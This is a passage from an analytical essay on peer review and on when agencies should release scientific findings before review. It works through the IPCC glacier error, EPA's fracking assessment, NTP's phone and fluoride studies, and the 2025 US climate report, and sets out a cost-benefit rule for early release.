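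Critics also call peer review slow. Clinical preprints took a median of six months to reach a journal in the sample Janda and colleagues studied, and *The academic impact of Open Science* gives an average of 16 months for three branches of mathematics. Delays are often unrelated to how closely scholars read a paper, according to *The present and future of peer review*, and economists get around them by citing working papers.

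Critics also say that reviewers are conservative, because they tend to be established experts who may resist a finding that upsets their field. The 72,644-paper study slightly supports this, since claims became more cautious twice as often as more confident (8.4% against 4.2%). But the commenter on PREreview doubted this measure because, in a test sample, the model labelled 25.5% of pairs as having a shift in tone, while human experts labelled only 11.1% that way. The last complaint is capture, meaning that whoever picks the reviewers can get the answer they want, as in the tyre example.

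Defenders of peer review can reply that Cochrane found a shortage of good trials of it, not that it does nothing. Published papers also do better on some measures. In *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, 43% of journal articles reported the same main outcomes as the trial's public registration, compared with 25% of preprints. Some of that gap may exist because journals are more likely to accept better papers, but choosing those papers is also part of a reviewer's job.

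In Brierley and colleagues' sample, journals published the COVID-19 papers a median of 19 days after the preprints appeared. Much of the usual delay is therefore waiting time, which an agency could cut by booking reviewers early. Reviewers' caution helps when a draft overstates a weak result, but does harm when it waters down a correct warning.

Capture is the hardest criticism of peer review to answer. Skipping review does not remove the problem, because the agency then judges its own work alone. But if officials have packed the panel, review can leave the public worse off than no review. The assessment gains an undeserved reputation for independent scrutiny, and it becomes harder to correct because the budget office's guidelines presume that peer-reviewed work is objective.

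## Publishing a draft for open review before adopting it

Publishing a draft for comment before adopting it is one defence against a packed review panel, because an official cannot pick everyone who might read the draft. The risk is that people treat the draft as the final finding.

### How the IPCC reviews its drafts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a partly open version of this process. Two United Nations bodies set it up in 1988 to assess climate research for governments, and more than a thousand volunteer scientists write and review each assessment. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), each volume goes through four steps.

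1. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. The authors revise it, and governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks.
3. The authors revise it again, in consultation with "review editors".
4. Governments meet to accept the volume as a whole and to approve its short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the same material. They make sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to a guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies. The authors still have the final say.

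The IPCC gives its drafts to reviewers in confidence and asks them not to quote or cite the text, although some governments have passed the second draft on to other interested people. The panel posts the drafts, all the comments and the authors' replies on its website only after governments have accepted the volume. Outsiders still see much more of the review than they would at the US National Academies, which keep reviewers' comments confidential.

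### How the 2035 glacier claim got through

In the Asia chapter of its 2007 assessment, the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by predicting that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim* (Vaughan, 2010) reported that the claim came from a 1999 interview with a scientist, not from the scientific literature.

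Because the IPCC publishes its review comments, outsiders could later trace how the claim survived. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, did so in *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the United Nations and the IPCC commissioned. Reviewers had submitted 1,553 comments on the Asia chapter over the two rounds. Six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft, and none criticised it.

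In the second round, two experts challenged the claim. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University noticed the contradiction and wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors did not change the text and recorded that they had "missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the very large glaciers in the west of the range, and cited measurements suggesting that those were growing. The authors replied that they had not been able to get the papers and would consider them for the final version. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for it to be referenced or deleted. The authors cut the boxes from that summary and shortened its regional statements, but the 2035 date stayed in the chapter and in a separate technical summary.

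The reviewers had therefore done their job, but the authors did not act on the warning and the review editors did not make them. The *BMJ* experiments with planted errors did not test for this kind of failure, because they measured only whether reviewers notice a mistake.

The claim stood for almost three years, and people quoted it widely because hundreds of millions depend on water from these glaciers. On 20 January 2010, IPCC leaders (2010) admitted that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and regretted that the assessment had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. They stood by its broader conclusion that glacier losses would accelerate during the century and reduce water supplies. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency also found that the errors did not affect the assessment's key findings.

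The InterAcademy Council judged the IPCC's process successful overall but recommended changes. It wanted review editors to use their full authority over the authors and to summarize the most serious comments, so that authors would answer those in detail, other substantive comments briefly and editorial ones not at all. Reviewers had made 90,000 comments on the drafts of the 2007 assessment, and an author working through thousands of them against a deadline can easily spend no more time on a fatal objection than on a punctuation error.

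The council's third concern was unreviewed sources like the WWF report. The IPCC already required authors to check the quality of such sources and label them in the reference list, but the council found few labels in the 2007 volumes. It asked the panel to enforce the rule and specify which kinds of source were unacceptable.

The panel revised its procedures in 2011, and the 2013 version includes a protocol for handling possible errors. The council had also warned that the review was not truly independent, because the people responsible for preparing a volume chose its review editors. Under the 2013 procedures, the same working group leadership still selects both the authors and the review editors.

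### Consultations at the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority advises the European Union on risks in food, and panels of outside scientists write its opinions. On sensitive subjects, a panel endorses a draft and the authority posts it for anyone to comment on. The panel then revises and adopts the draft, and the authority publishes the comments with the panel's answers.

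A figure can change considerably between the draft and the final version. In December 2021 a panel proposed cutting the safe daily intake of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.04 nanograms, which is 100,000 times lower. The final opinion of April 2023 set the limit at 0.2 nanograms, five times the draft figure. The practical conclusion stayed the same, because many Europeans were taking in too much under either figure.

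This is public comment rather than peer review, and the panel judges the objections to its own work. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed with the panel's method and in 2023 derived a limit 1,000 times higher than the panel's final one. A document can also be open for comment without being a draft, as the US Department of Energy's 2025 climate report was.

### The EPA fracking assessment

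Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, means pumping water, chemicals and sand into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. By 2015 fracked wells produced two-thirds of US natural gas. In 2009 Congress urged EPA to study whether fracking harmed drinking water, and the agency spent about six years and $29 million doing so.

Scientists need to test nearby water before and after drilling to find out whether a well has polluted it. EPA tried to arrange such tests with oil and gas companies but never reached an agreement with any. Many landowners who had complained of pollution had also signed confidential settlements. The agency knew of more than two dozen cases in which fracking had affected water resources, but it could not tell how many it had missed. Twenty-five known cases would suggest a total of about 2,500 if investigators had looked closely at one well in 100, but the total would be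 25 if they had looked closely at every well.

In *EPA's late changes to fracking study downplayed risk of polluted drinking water*, Scheck and Tong (2016) used internal documents to show how the draft's main message changed in the six weeks before its release.

| Date | Document | Main message |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2015 | Internal draft of the summary | Fracking has contaminated drinking water in documented cases, but their number is "quite low" |
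| 12 May 2015 | Internal draft of the summary | "We did not find evidence of widespread, systemic impacts"; this could mean that effects are rare or reflect "other limiting factors" |
| 4 June 2015 | Published draft | EPA found no evidence that fracking has led to "widespread, systemic impacts" |
| 4 June 2015 | News release | Fracking activities "have not led to widespread, systemic impacts" |
| 13 December 2016 | Final report | Fracking can affect drinking water "under some circumstances"; EPA could not estimate how often |

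The last change before publication matters most. An agency with little data can truthfully report that it found no evidence of widespread harm, but it needs much better data to say that there has been none, as EPA (2015) did in the subheading of its news release. Further down, the release listed several ways in which fracking could pollute water and explained that the agency would finalise the study after peer review and public comment.

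Scheck and Tong could not establish who added the phrase, but they found that EPA officials had met White House advisers on 4 May and discussed being "clear on messaging". Ken Kopocis, a former EPA official involved in the study, defended the wording, saying that scientists have to use some judgment when information is incomplete. Thomas Burke, the agency's science adviser, maintained that EPA's scientists had written the sentence.

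The draft was not formally a finding, because the web page for EPA's *Assessment of the Potential Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* carried the Peer Review Bulletin's disclaimer. But the Bulletin does not cover press releases, and most people learned about the draft from the news. *EPA draft assessment finds no widespread harm to drinking water from fracturing* (2015) appeared in the Oil & Gas Journal, a trade publication, on the day of release. The headline in the National Law Review (2015) left out the word "draft". Within a day, an industry group in Pennsylvania had compiled a reel of television reports, nearly all about the lack of impact.

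EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, held a public meeting on the draft in October 2015 and finished its review in August 2016. It told the agency that major findings in the summary were ambiguous and appeared inconsistent with the data in the body of the report. The board recommended that EPA provide quantitative analysis if it wanted to keep the conclusion. The board's chair, Peter Thorne, said this meant first defining "widespread" and "systemic" and then producing numbers. Four of the 30 members dissented, and EPA's head, Gina McCarthy, noted that all four had ties to the oil and gas industry. Researchers writing in Resources, a magazine from the think tank Resources for the Future, considered the board's concern appropriate because the effects on drinking water sources are local and hard to extrapolate to a whole country.

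Open review also improved the content. EPA's draft had left out three places where residents blamed fracking for bad water: Dimock in Pennsylvania, Parker County in Texas and Pavillion in Wyoming. A Dimock landowner spoke to the board. The board asked EPA to include the three cases, and EPA did so in the final report. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, complained that landowners' testimony had swayed the board.

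The final report came out on 13 December 2016 without the disputed sentence. EPA had found effects on drinking water at every stage of the process, some of them severe enough to make private wells unusable. It could not estimate how often these effects occurred nationally because of gaps in the data. Burke told reporters that the old sentence "could not be quantitatively supported" and had not clearly communicated the findings (Scheck and Tong, 2016, *EPA reverses course, highlights fracking contamination of drinking water*).

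By then the first message had circulated for 18 months. Industry groups were using it to argue for fracking in Maryland, and TriplePundit (2016), a business news site, judged that EPA could no longer reset public perceptions. The correction was also misunderstood. Resources for the Future's *New Blog* reported that some environmentalists took the deletion to mean that the harm was widespread, and pointed out that most of the report had hardly changed. *EPAs Final Assessment Regarding the Impact of Hydraulic Fracturing*, from the law firm Modrall Sperling, told readers that the takeaway was essentially the same because EPA still could not point to any widespread impacts. That is accurate, but it omits that EPA lacked the data to detect them.

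### Keeping a draft's headline from becoming the finding

The most drastic safeguard is to keep drafts confidential, as the IPCC does. If EPA had done this, its draft would probably not have made headlines in June 2015 unless someone leaked it. But residents of Dimock would not have had a chance to object to the draft. Confidentiality also doesn't prevent harm from errors that survive review, such as the glacier claim, which caused damage when it appeared in the final version.

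An agency can instead publish the draft and leave the conclusion out of the announcement. EPA did something similar in December 2012, when it released a progress report that described the fracking study's work so far without drawing conclusions. In June 2015 it could have announced that a draft was ready for review and listed the questions it wanted reviewers to examine, without holding a press call about the top finding. Reporters would still have read the summary, so this would probably have softened the headlines rather than prevented them.

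It would help more if outsiders checked the summary and the news release before publication. EPA's full draft ran to 998 pages, but the executive summary was only 28. Three specialists could have compared those 28 pages with the underlying chapters in a week or two, and they might well have raised the board's main objection 14 months earlier. The IPCC sends its Summary for Policymakers to experts and governments along with the second draft, and its authors can refuse changes that conflict with the full volume. Even so, the Dutch agency found that the 2007 summary on climate impacts emphasized negative effects more than the chapters did.

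Reviewers of a summary need claims precise enough to test. The InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute easily, and EPA's phrase "widespread, systemic impacts" was vague in the same way. If EPA had written that fracking had polluted fewer than one in 1,000 nearby water wells, its own scientists would have seen at once that they had no data to support the claim.

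Finally, an agency that changes a headline conclusion should announce the change as prominently as it announced the original. The headline and subheading of EPA's December 2016 news release gave the new conclusion without mentioning the old one, so a reader had to compare two documents or follow the press coverage to learn that the agency had withdrawn a sentence. EPA answered the board's comments in a 228-page document, but released it in January 2017, a month after the final report was in the news.

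## Releasing early because the finding is urgent, and the cost of waiting

Unlike EPA's reassuring sentence about fracking, a warning that a product is making people ill is urgent, because more people fall ill while specialists read the draft.

Urgency is the strongest argument for releasing a finding before review. Most medical preprints kept their main conclusions when journals published them, so an agency that spends six months on review may publish much the same warning six months late. The Peer Review Bulletin reflects part of this argument by exempting time-sensitive health findings.

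In 2016 the US National Toxicology Program, a federal body that tests whether substances harm people's health, released part of a study on mobile phones early. In 2022 it was ready to publish a review of fluoride, but the review took more than two years to appear.

### Mobile phones and tumours in rats

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for the phone study in 1999. Scientists housed rats in shielded chambers and exposed them to GSM or CDMA phone signals for about nine hours a day, from the womb until about age two. Each group had 90 animals of one sex and received 1.5, 3 or 6 watts per kilogram of body weight. The lowest exposure equals the US limit for any one part of a phone user's body.

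In *NTP Toxicology and Carcinogenicity Studies of Cell Phone Radiofrequency Radiation*, Wyde (2016) reported that none of the 90 unexposed male rats developed a malignant schwannoma of the heart, a rare tumour of nerve tissue. At the highest dose, five of 90 males exposed to GSM signals developed one, as did six of 90 exposed to CDMA signals. In four of the six exposed groups, two or three males had gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and no unexposed male did. Female rats showed no clear effect.

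The programme posted these results on 27 May 2016, when it had yet to examine most of the other tissues and expected to send reviewers the full draft in 2017 or 2018. It explained that so many people use phones that even a very small increase in disease could matter for public health, and that public interest was high. By then it could hardly have kept the findings quiet, because Microwave News, a newsletter on radiation, had reported them earlier that week, according to Scientific American's *Major Cell Phone Radiation Study Reignites Cancer Questions*.

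The programme had asked several scientists to review the partial report, and it published their criticisms as an appendix. Michael Lauer, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the programme's parent body, wrote that he was "unable to accept the authors' conclusions". He suspected that the experiment had too few animals to detect a real effect reliably, which makes any positive result more likely to be a fluke. Four other reviewers, three of them from NIH, also raised questions, according to CBS News' *NIH Experts Question Federal Study Linking Cellphones To Tumors*.

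Two oddities in the unexposed rats supported the critics. In the programme's earlier experiments, 2% of unexposed males had developed gliomas. At that rate, a group of 90 would have none about 16% of the time, so chance could explain part of the difference. The unexposed males also had less time to develop tumours, because only 28% of them survived to the end of the study, compared with 50% to 62% of the exposed males.

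About 150 news outlets joined the programme's press call, and NIEHS (2016), the institute that houses the programme, counted more than 1,700 stories. The Wall Street Journal called the finding "explosive" and described the study as peer-reviewed, according to Physics Today's *Wall Street Journal trumpets “explosive finding” on cell phones and cancer* (2016). Matthew Herper of Forbes complained that readers had learned the reasons to be scared before the reasons to calm down. But Herper and others could quote Lauer on the first day because the programme had published his objections with the data.

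### How the 2018 panel changed the conclusion

The programme rates evidence that something causes cancer as clear, some, equivocal or none. Its full drafts, released in February 2018, were much less alarming, although the data had hardly changed. In March, a panel of outside specialists reviewed the drafts in public over three days and voted for stronger ratings. The programme adopted them in its final reports that November.

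| Tumours in male rats | Partial report, May 2016 | Draft, February 2018 | Panel's rating, adopted November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Probably due to the exposure | Some evidence | Clear evidence |
| Brain | Probably due to the exposure, with less confidence than for the heart | Equivocal evidence | Some evidence |
| Adrenal gland | Not covered | Equivocal evidence | Some evidence |

The staff and the panel disagreed mainly about which unexposed rats to compare the exposed rats with, according to Microwave News' *“Clear Evidence” of Cell Phone Cancer Risk, Say Leading Pathologists* (2018). In one set of exposed groups, 16% to 31% of males had adrenal tumours, compared with 12.5% of unexposed males in the same experiment. But the average for unexposed males in earlier experiments was 20.1%, so the staff thought the difference might be due to chance. The panel relied on the comparison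 within the same experiment and voted six to four, with one abstention, to raise the rating.

Rats on the highest GSM dose also had slightly fewer brain tumours than rats on the lower doses, which made the staff doubt that the radiation was responsible. An electrical engineer advising the panel told its members not to expect the effects of radio waves to rise steadily with dose. The panel voted seven to four to raise the rating for brain tumours.

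Review strengthened the conclusion here, although it is supposed to tone down hasty alarms. Later evidence pointed against it. Teams in Japan and Korea repeated part of the experiment with the same strain of rat and a CDMA signal at 4 watts per kilogram. *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a heart schwannoma in one of 68 exposed rats in Japan and in one rat from each of two unexposed groups of 70. The Korean team found no significant increase in tumours either.

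These replications weaken the American finding but cannot rule it out. In the original study, three of 90 males had heart schwannomas at 3 watts per kilogram of CDMA. If that were the true rate, a group of 68 would still contain one case or none about a third of the time. In *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, noted the same limit on detecting rare tumours but read the two studies as further evidence against a link.

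Although the number of phone users made the subject of the 2016 release important, a finding is urgent only if people can protect themselves by acting on it sooner. The early release gave the public 30 months' more notice than the final reports would have, but people could do little with it beyond using a headset or speakerphone, which the FDA already suggested to anyone who was worried. The programme warned against applying the results directly to human phone use. When the full drafts appeared, the FDA official responsible for phones called the evidence "mostly equivocal or ambiguous", according to Microwave News' *What Changed at NTP?*, and the agency changed nothing.

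### The fluoride review

Many American towns add fluoride to their drinking water to prevent tooth decay, and advocates argue that poorer areas with more decay need it most. In 2016 the National Toxicology Program began a review of whether fluoride also harms the developing brain. It had just reviewed the animal studies, which, according to the Collaborative for Health and Environment (2024), gave low to moderate evidence of effects on learning and memory.

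The programme released a draft in 2019, concluding that fluoride is "presumed to be a cognitive neurodevelopmental hazard to humans". A National Academies committee reviewed the draft and found that the programme had not adequately supported this conclusion. Lowry (2020) reported in *National Academies Completes Review of National Toxicology Program's Draft Monograph on Fluoride* that the committee stressed this did not make the conclusion wrong. The programme revised the draft and kept the conclusion. The committee's *Review of the Revised NTP Monograph* again found the case unconvincing.

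The programme then dropped the hazard label. It split the work into a monograph on the state of the science and a separate paper pooling the results of many studies, according to *NTP's pending report on fluoride* (NCDHHS, 2024), a presentation by North Carolina's health department. In April 2022 the National Toxicology Program (2022) answered the Academies' second review point by point.

The monograph was ready for release in May 2022 but did not come out. Five outside experts had reviewed it in addition to the two Academies reviews, which court records showed was more review than usual for such a document, according to Mother Jones (2023). The Fluoride Action Network, a campaign group, accused a senior health department official of blocking it. That December, the government told a federal court that the programme's director would decide the following year whether to release the documents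 at all, Bloomberg Law's *Agency Verdict on Whether Fluoride Harms IQ May Not Be Published* (2022) reported.

Campaigners had sued EPA to make it restrict fluoride in drinking water. The case went to trial in June 2020, but the judge paused it and in January 2022 was still unwilling to continue without the final review. When no final review appeared, the judge let the case go ahead. The campaigners' lawyers obtained the draft, but EPA objected to releasing anything except a final version, and the court put the draft under a protective order, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In March 2023 the parties agreed to make the draft public, along with the reviewers' comments and the programme's replies. The campaigners announced it as a "suppressed government report".

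The National Toxicology Program published its final *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* in August 2024. It concluded with moderate confidence that higher exposures, such as water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, are associated with lower IQ in children. The programme found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level US health officials recommend for drinking water, has any effect. The American Dental Association still objected, arguing in ADA News that many of the underlying studies relied on single urine samples, which are a poor guide to long-term exposure.

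The Academies' reviews were worth the wait. The 2019 wording seemed to apply to every town that fluoridates its water, while the final wording applies to fluoride levels about twice as high as those towns use. If officials had adopted the first draft as a finding, some councils would probably have stopped fluoridating, and children would have had more tooth decay.

The 27-month wait after May 2022 is much harder to defend. Three groups of reviewers had already examined the work, so another review was less likely to turn up a serious mistake. Meanwhile, the judge and the public had to argue over an unofficial version. When the final review came out, it helped lead to a ruling that EPA must regulate fluoridation, according to Inside EPA's *EPA Advisors Press NTP On Fluoride Toxicity Report Key To TSCA Ruling* (2024). Some of EPA's advisers thought the ruling could undercut public health.

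### The weekly report that skips outside reviewers

The CDC publishes its *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* on the principle that some health news cannot wait. A June 1981 article in it on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia turned out to be the first published account of AIDS. Delaying that article several months for outside review would have been indefensible.

CDC scientists write many of the papers, and their colleagues and managers clear each one before the journal's editors publish it. No outside specialists have to approve it. A former insider told the newsletter Inside Medicine that the journal is "considered the 'voice of CDC'", so its papers need to be consistent with the agency's recommendations. This can cause trouble when a study's results don't suit the agency's leaders.

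The vaccine study that the CDC stopped in 2026 had passed this internal clearance. It used a "test-negative" design, which compares patients who come to hospital with similar symptoms and test positive for COVID-19 with those who test negative. If 10% of the positive patients and 18% of the negative ones had been vaccinated, for example, the odds of having been vaccinated would be about half as high among the positive patients, so researchers would estimate that the vaccine was about 49% effective. The method assumes that vaccinated and unvaccinated patients are otherwise similar enough to compare, which critics doubt.

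Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's acting head, met the authors and asked them to change the method. They refused, and the journal rejected the paper. *After pulling vaccine study, Bhattacharya criticizes long-running CDC publication* (Cohen, 2026, in *Science*) reports that he then criticised the journal for having no outside peer review. Former CDC officials replied that internal review is rigorous and suits a journal that has to publish quickly. Debra Houry, the agency's chief medical officer until 2025, told KEYT that it was "really too late" to ask for a new method. She had reviewed the journal's papers for about four years and had very rarely rejected one at that stage. Houry had resigned in protest at the health secretary's removal of the previous director, and neither she nor Bhattacharya was a neutral witness.

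Bhattacharya had a point about this study. It estimated how well a vaccine had worked over a winter that was nearly over by March, so the result mattered mainly for people deciding whether to get vaccinated the following autumn. The CDC could have sent the paper to outside reviewers and still published it in time for those decisions. *JAMA Network Open* reviewed and published it within 96 days of the CDC's planned date.

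But the absence of outside reviewers doesn't explain why the CDC stopped the paper. The agency could have recruited some, and the journal had published its recent flu study without them. Some experts told *Science* that outside review might also have protected the authors. An official can overrule colleagues fairly quietly, but would find it harder to overrule three independent specialists whose reports the agency has to publish.

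### A rule for deciding

A simple rule can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of being wrong. An agency should release a finding before review if

p·B·T > (1 − p)·(H·T + d·C)

The table defines each letter and works through two invented cases. In one, a health agency has linked 20 serious eye infections to a brand of eye drops, which patients could easily replace with another brand. The other is the tyre report, whose $700 million cost to schools is about $58 million a month.

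| Letter | Meaning | Eye drops | Tyre surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the finding is right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| T | Months that review would take | 3 | 6 |
| B | Benefit per month if people act on a correct finding | $10 million | $20 million |
| H | Harm per month if people act on a mistaken finding | $2 million | $58 million |
| d | Chance that review would catch a mistake | 0.5 | 0.6 |
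| C | Credibility cost of withdrawing the finding | $20 million | $100 million |
| | Left side: expected benefit | $24 million | $84 million |
| | Right side: expected cost | $3.2 million | $122.4 million |
| | Decision | Release | Wait |

The left side is the value of getting a correct warning T months sooner. On the right, the harm H counts for all T months, because waiting would have kept people from acting on the mistake during that time. The loss of credibility counts only when review would have caught the mistake. Otherwise the agency would have lost the same trust by publishing the mistake after review.

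For the eye drops, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 × 3, or $24 million. The expected cost is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 0.5 × 20), or $3.2 million. The agency should release the warning as long as p is above about 35%, even if it thinks the finding is more likely wrong than right.

The tyre case is much closer. At p = 0.7 the agency should wait, but at p = 0.8 the benefit rises to $96 million and the cost falls to $81.6 million, so it should publish. Few agencies can tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance, and the scientists who wrote a draft will tend to choose the higher number. When such a small change in p reverses the rule's answer, it is safer to get the review.

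### What a "provisional" label changes

An agency can publish early and call its finding provisional. It then loses less credibility (C) if it has to withdraw the finding, because it promised less. But fewer people act on a provisional warning, which lowers both the benefit (B) and the harm (H).

If the label halves the number of schools that replace their tyre surfaces and cuts the credibility cost to $25 million, the expected benefit falls to $42 million and the expected cost to $56.7 million. The agency should still wait, although publishing would now be a smaller mistake. Even if the label removed the credibility cost, the schools' wasted money would exceed the expected benefit.

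The label is a bad idea for the eye drops. If half the patients ignored a provisional warning, the expected benefit would drop from $24 million to $12 million, while the agency would save only about $2 million in expected costs.

Labelling an early release as preliminary helps most when the finding is doubtful and the precaution is cheap, as with the phone study. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being right and needs 24 months of review. Acting on it during that time brings $1 million a month if it is right and costs $100,000 a month if it is wrong. If it is wrong, review has a 50% chance of catching the mistake, and the retraction would cost the agency $40 million in credibility. Without a label, early release has an expected benefit of $7.2 million and an expected cost of $15.7 million, so the agency should wait. If a label halves the response and cuts the credibility cost to $5 million,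 the expected benefit is $3.6 million and the expected cost is $2.6 million, so the agency should publish with the label.

All this depends on readers noticing the label. The toxicology programme put "partial findings" in the title of its phone report, but many of the 1,700 stories were about whether phones cause cancer.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule accounts for the trust an agency can lose by publishing too early, but not by staying silent. The fluoride review shows that silence can damage trust too. Once people learned that officials had held back a finished document, campaigners could call it suppressed, and readers had reason to wonder what else officials had withheld.

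The rule also treats T as a fixed number, but officials who dislike a finding can keep asking for more review. An agency that expects a three-month review should announce the deadline in advance and publicly explain any delay.

Most findings are also not simply right or wrong. The reviewers of the fluoride draft narrowed its conclusion to higher exposures rather than reversing it. A rule with a single p would count the 2019 draft as either a success or a failure, when it was partly right but too broad.

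Some harm continues after the review, such as harm from AI models that people have already downloaded. A school that has torn up a safe playground cannot get its money back when the agency corrects the mistake. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, but a town may reasonably give more weight to children with asthma than to the taxpayers who fund playgrounds.

Finally, the rule considers only skipping review or waiting for a full one, but an agency can often shorten the review instead. If three specialists could check the eye drop finding in a week and still catch half of any mistakes, T would fall from three months to a quarter of a month. The expected benefit of skipping review would then be $2 million and the expected cost $2.1 million, so even this urgent warning could wait a week. To get a review that fast, an agency would have to recruit the specialists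 and check them for conflicts of interest before it had a finding for them to review.

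## The 2025 US climate report

The US Department of Energy published its 2025 climate report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, before outside specialists had reviewed it. The department was working to EPA's timetable, not responding to an emergency. EPA wanted to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and planned to cite the report as a reason to doubt the science. EPA's power to limit emissions from cars, power plants and other sources depended on that finding.

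### Five authors and EPA's deadline

In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five authors who had questioned mainstream climate science or policy to form the Climate Working Group. They were John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Judith Curry, a former chair of Earth and atmospheric sciences at Georgia Tech; Steven Koonin, a physicist who served in the Energy Department under President Obama; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian environmental economist. Curry (2025) recalled on her blog that the short deadline had worried her and that at first she was not sure she would put her name on the report.

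The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Its discussions became public only after a judge ordered the government to release the authors' emails. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several of these emails. On 14 April, a department official sent the authors extracts from the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work". On 19 April, an official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and that EPA's team wanted the document to be "DOE-branded". On 24 April, they were told that EPA would wait for the report and include it in its rulemaking.

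In *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, Waldman (2026) reports that Spencer hoped the group would raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call EPA's original reasoning into question. Spencer later told Waldman that the authors had been "kept in the dark" about how the government would use their work. McKitrick insisted in *How A Highly Politicized “Follow The Science” Crowd Is Using Litigation* that the authors had stayed well away from EPA's reconsideration of the finding. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the April emails.

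But nobody has produced an email in which an official dictated a conclusion, and Wright wrote in his foreword that he had exerted no control over the authors' conclusions. Spencer pointed out that governments also use the IPCC's assessments as tools, and he is right that a policy purpose doesn't discredit an assessment. Here, though, an administration that wanted to repeal the finding had picked every author, which made an independent check more important than usual.

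### Eight reviewers inside the department

The department asked eight of its employees to review the draft. One called the draft's criticism of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement", Waldman reported. Another objected that it described how carbon dioxide helps plants grow without mentioning the gas's drawbacks. In his foreword, Wright criticised others for mixing science with policy and then declared that climate change is not the greatest threat facing humanity. A reviewer called it "hypocritical" to offer this value judgment without labelling it as one.

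Travis Fisher, the department adviser who helped organise the project, had told the authors his hunch was that "most comments will be rejected". McKitrick told Waldman that the authors went through all the comments carefully and revised the draft. Curry described the changes as "fairly minor". RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026), a post on a blog by climate scientists who strongly oppose the report, called them "trivial". Both sides therefore agree that the review changed little, but they disagree about whether the report should have changed more.

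Koonin nevertheless told readers of the *Wall Street Journal* that the report was peer-reviewed. That is true only in a weak sense, because in-house reviewers would rarely satisfy the Peer Review Bulletin's strict tier. The department also kept the reviewers' names and comments private until the lawsuit. Curry understood that the department would arrange a more formal external review later.

### A finding in one document and a draft in another

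On 29 July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) announced "a new report" and listed its key findings. The press release said the department had published the report as part of EPA's proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, and it did not use the word "draft". The same day, Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025), which invited comments on "the draft report".

EPA cited the report in its proposal without waiting for the comments. Waldman counted at least 16 citations, while the Environmental Defense Fund counted 22. As with the fracking study, the government promoted the report's conclusions while calling it a draft, but here a second agency also used it to justify a rule.

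The public had 30 days to comment. The department promised to consider every comment and summarise them by topic, but said it would not reply individually. It also said it might use the comments to plan future research. People submitted 2,833 comments, according to congress.wiki's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*. The attorneys general of New York, Massachusetts, 19 other states and the District of Columbia were among those who objected.

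Wright disbanded the group on 3 September, just after the comment period closed and the day before the government had to answer a lawsuit over the group's legality. That left nobody responsible for replying to the comments.

### Three of the scientific disputes

The authors and their critics agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they disagree about how much of the evidence for harm is solid. Several of the disputes are narrow enough to explain here.

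Greenhouse gases warm the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and cool the stratosphere above it. A brighter Sun should warm both layers, so scientists treat this pattern as a fingerprint of human influence. The report accepted that models predict the pattern, but argued that the stratosphere had stopped cooling around 2000 and had warmed a little since. It also suggested that scientists might have underestimated the Sun's contribution to recent warming.

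In making this argument, the report cited the work of Benjamin Santer, one of the first scientists to detect the fingerprint. SciTechDaily's *Leading Climate Scientist Rebuts “Factually Incorrect” US Government Climate Claims* (2026) says that Santer and three colleagues replied in the journal *AGU Advances* that the report had the science backwards, and that satellite measurements agree with what models predict for human-caused change. The disagreement is largely about which part of the stratosphere to examine. Near the bottom, the temperature has changed little since the late 1990s, partly because the ozone layer has begun to recover and ozone absorbs heat from sunlight. Higher up, where carbon dioxide has a stronger effect, the air has kept cooling. The report had a point about the lower stratosphere, but it was wrong to treat it as evidence against the whole pattern.

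**Sea level.** The report states that global sea level has risen about eight inches since 1900, that sinking land explains most of the regional differences, and that US tide gauges taken together "show no obvious acceleration". One of the department's reviewers had called it misleading to say that the trend in those gauges is not accelerating. If the reviewer quoted the draft accurately, the response was at most to add the word "obvious".

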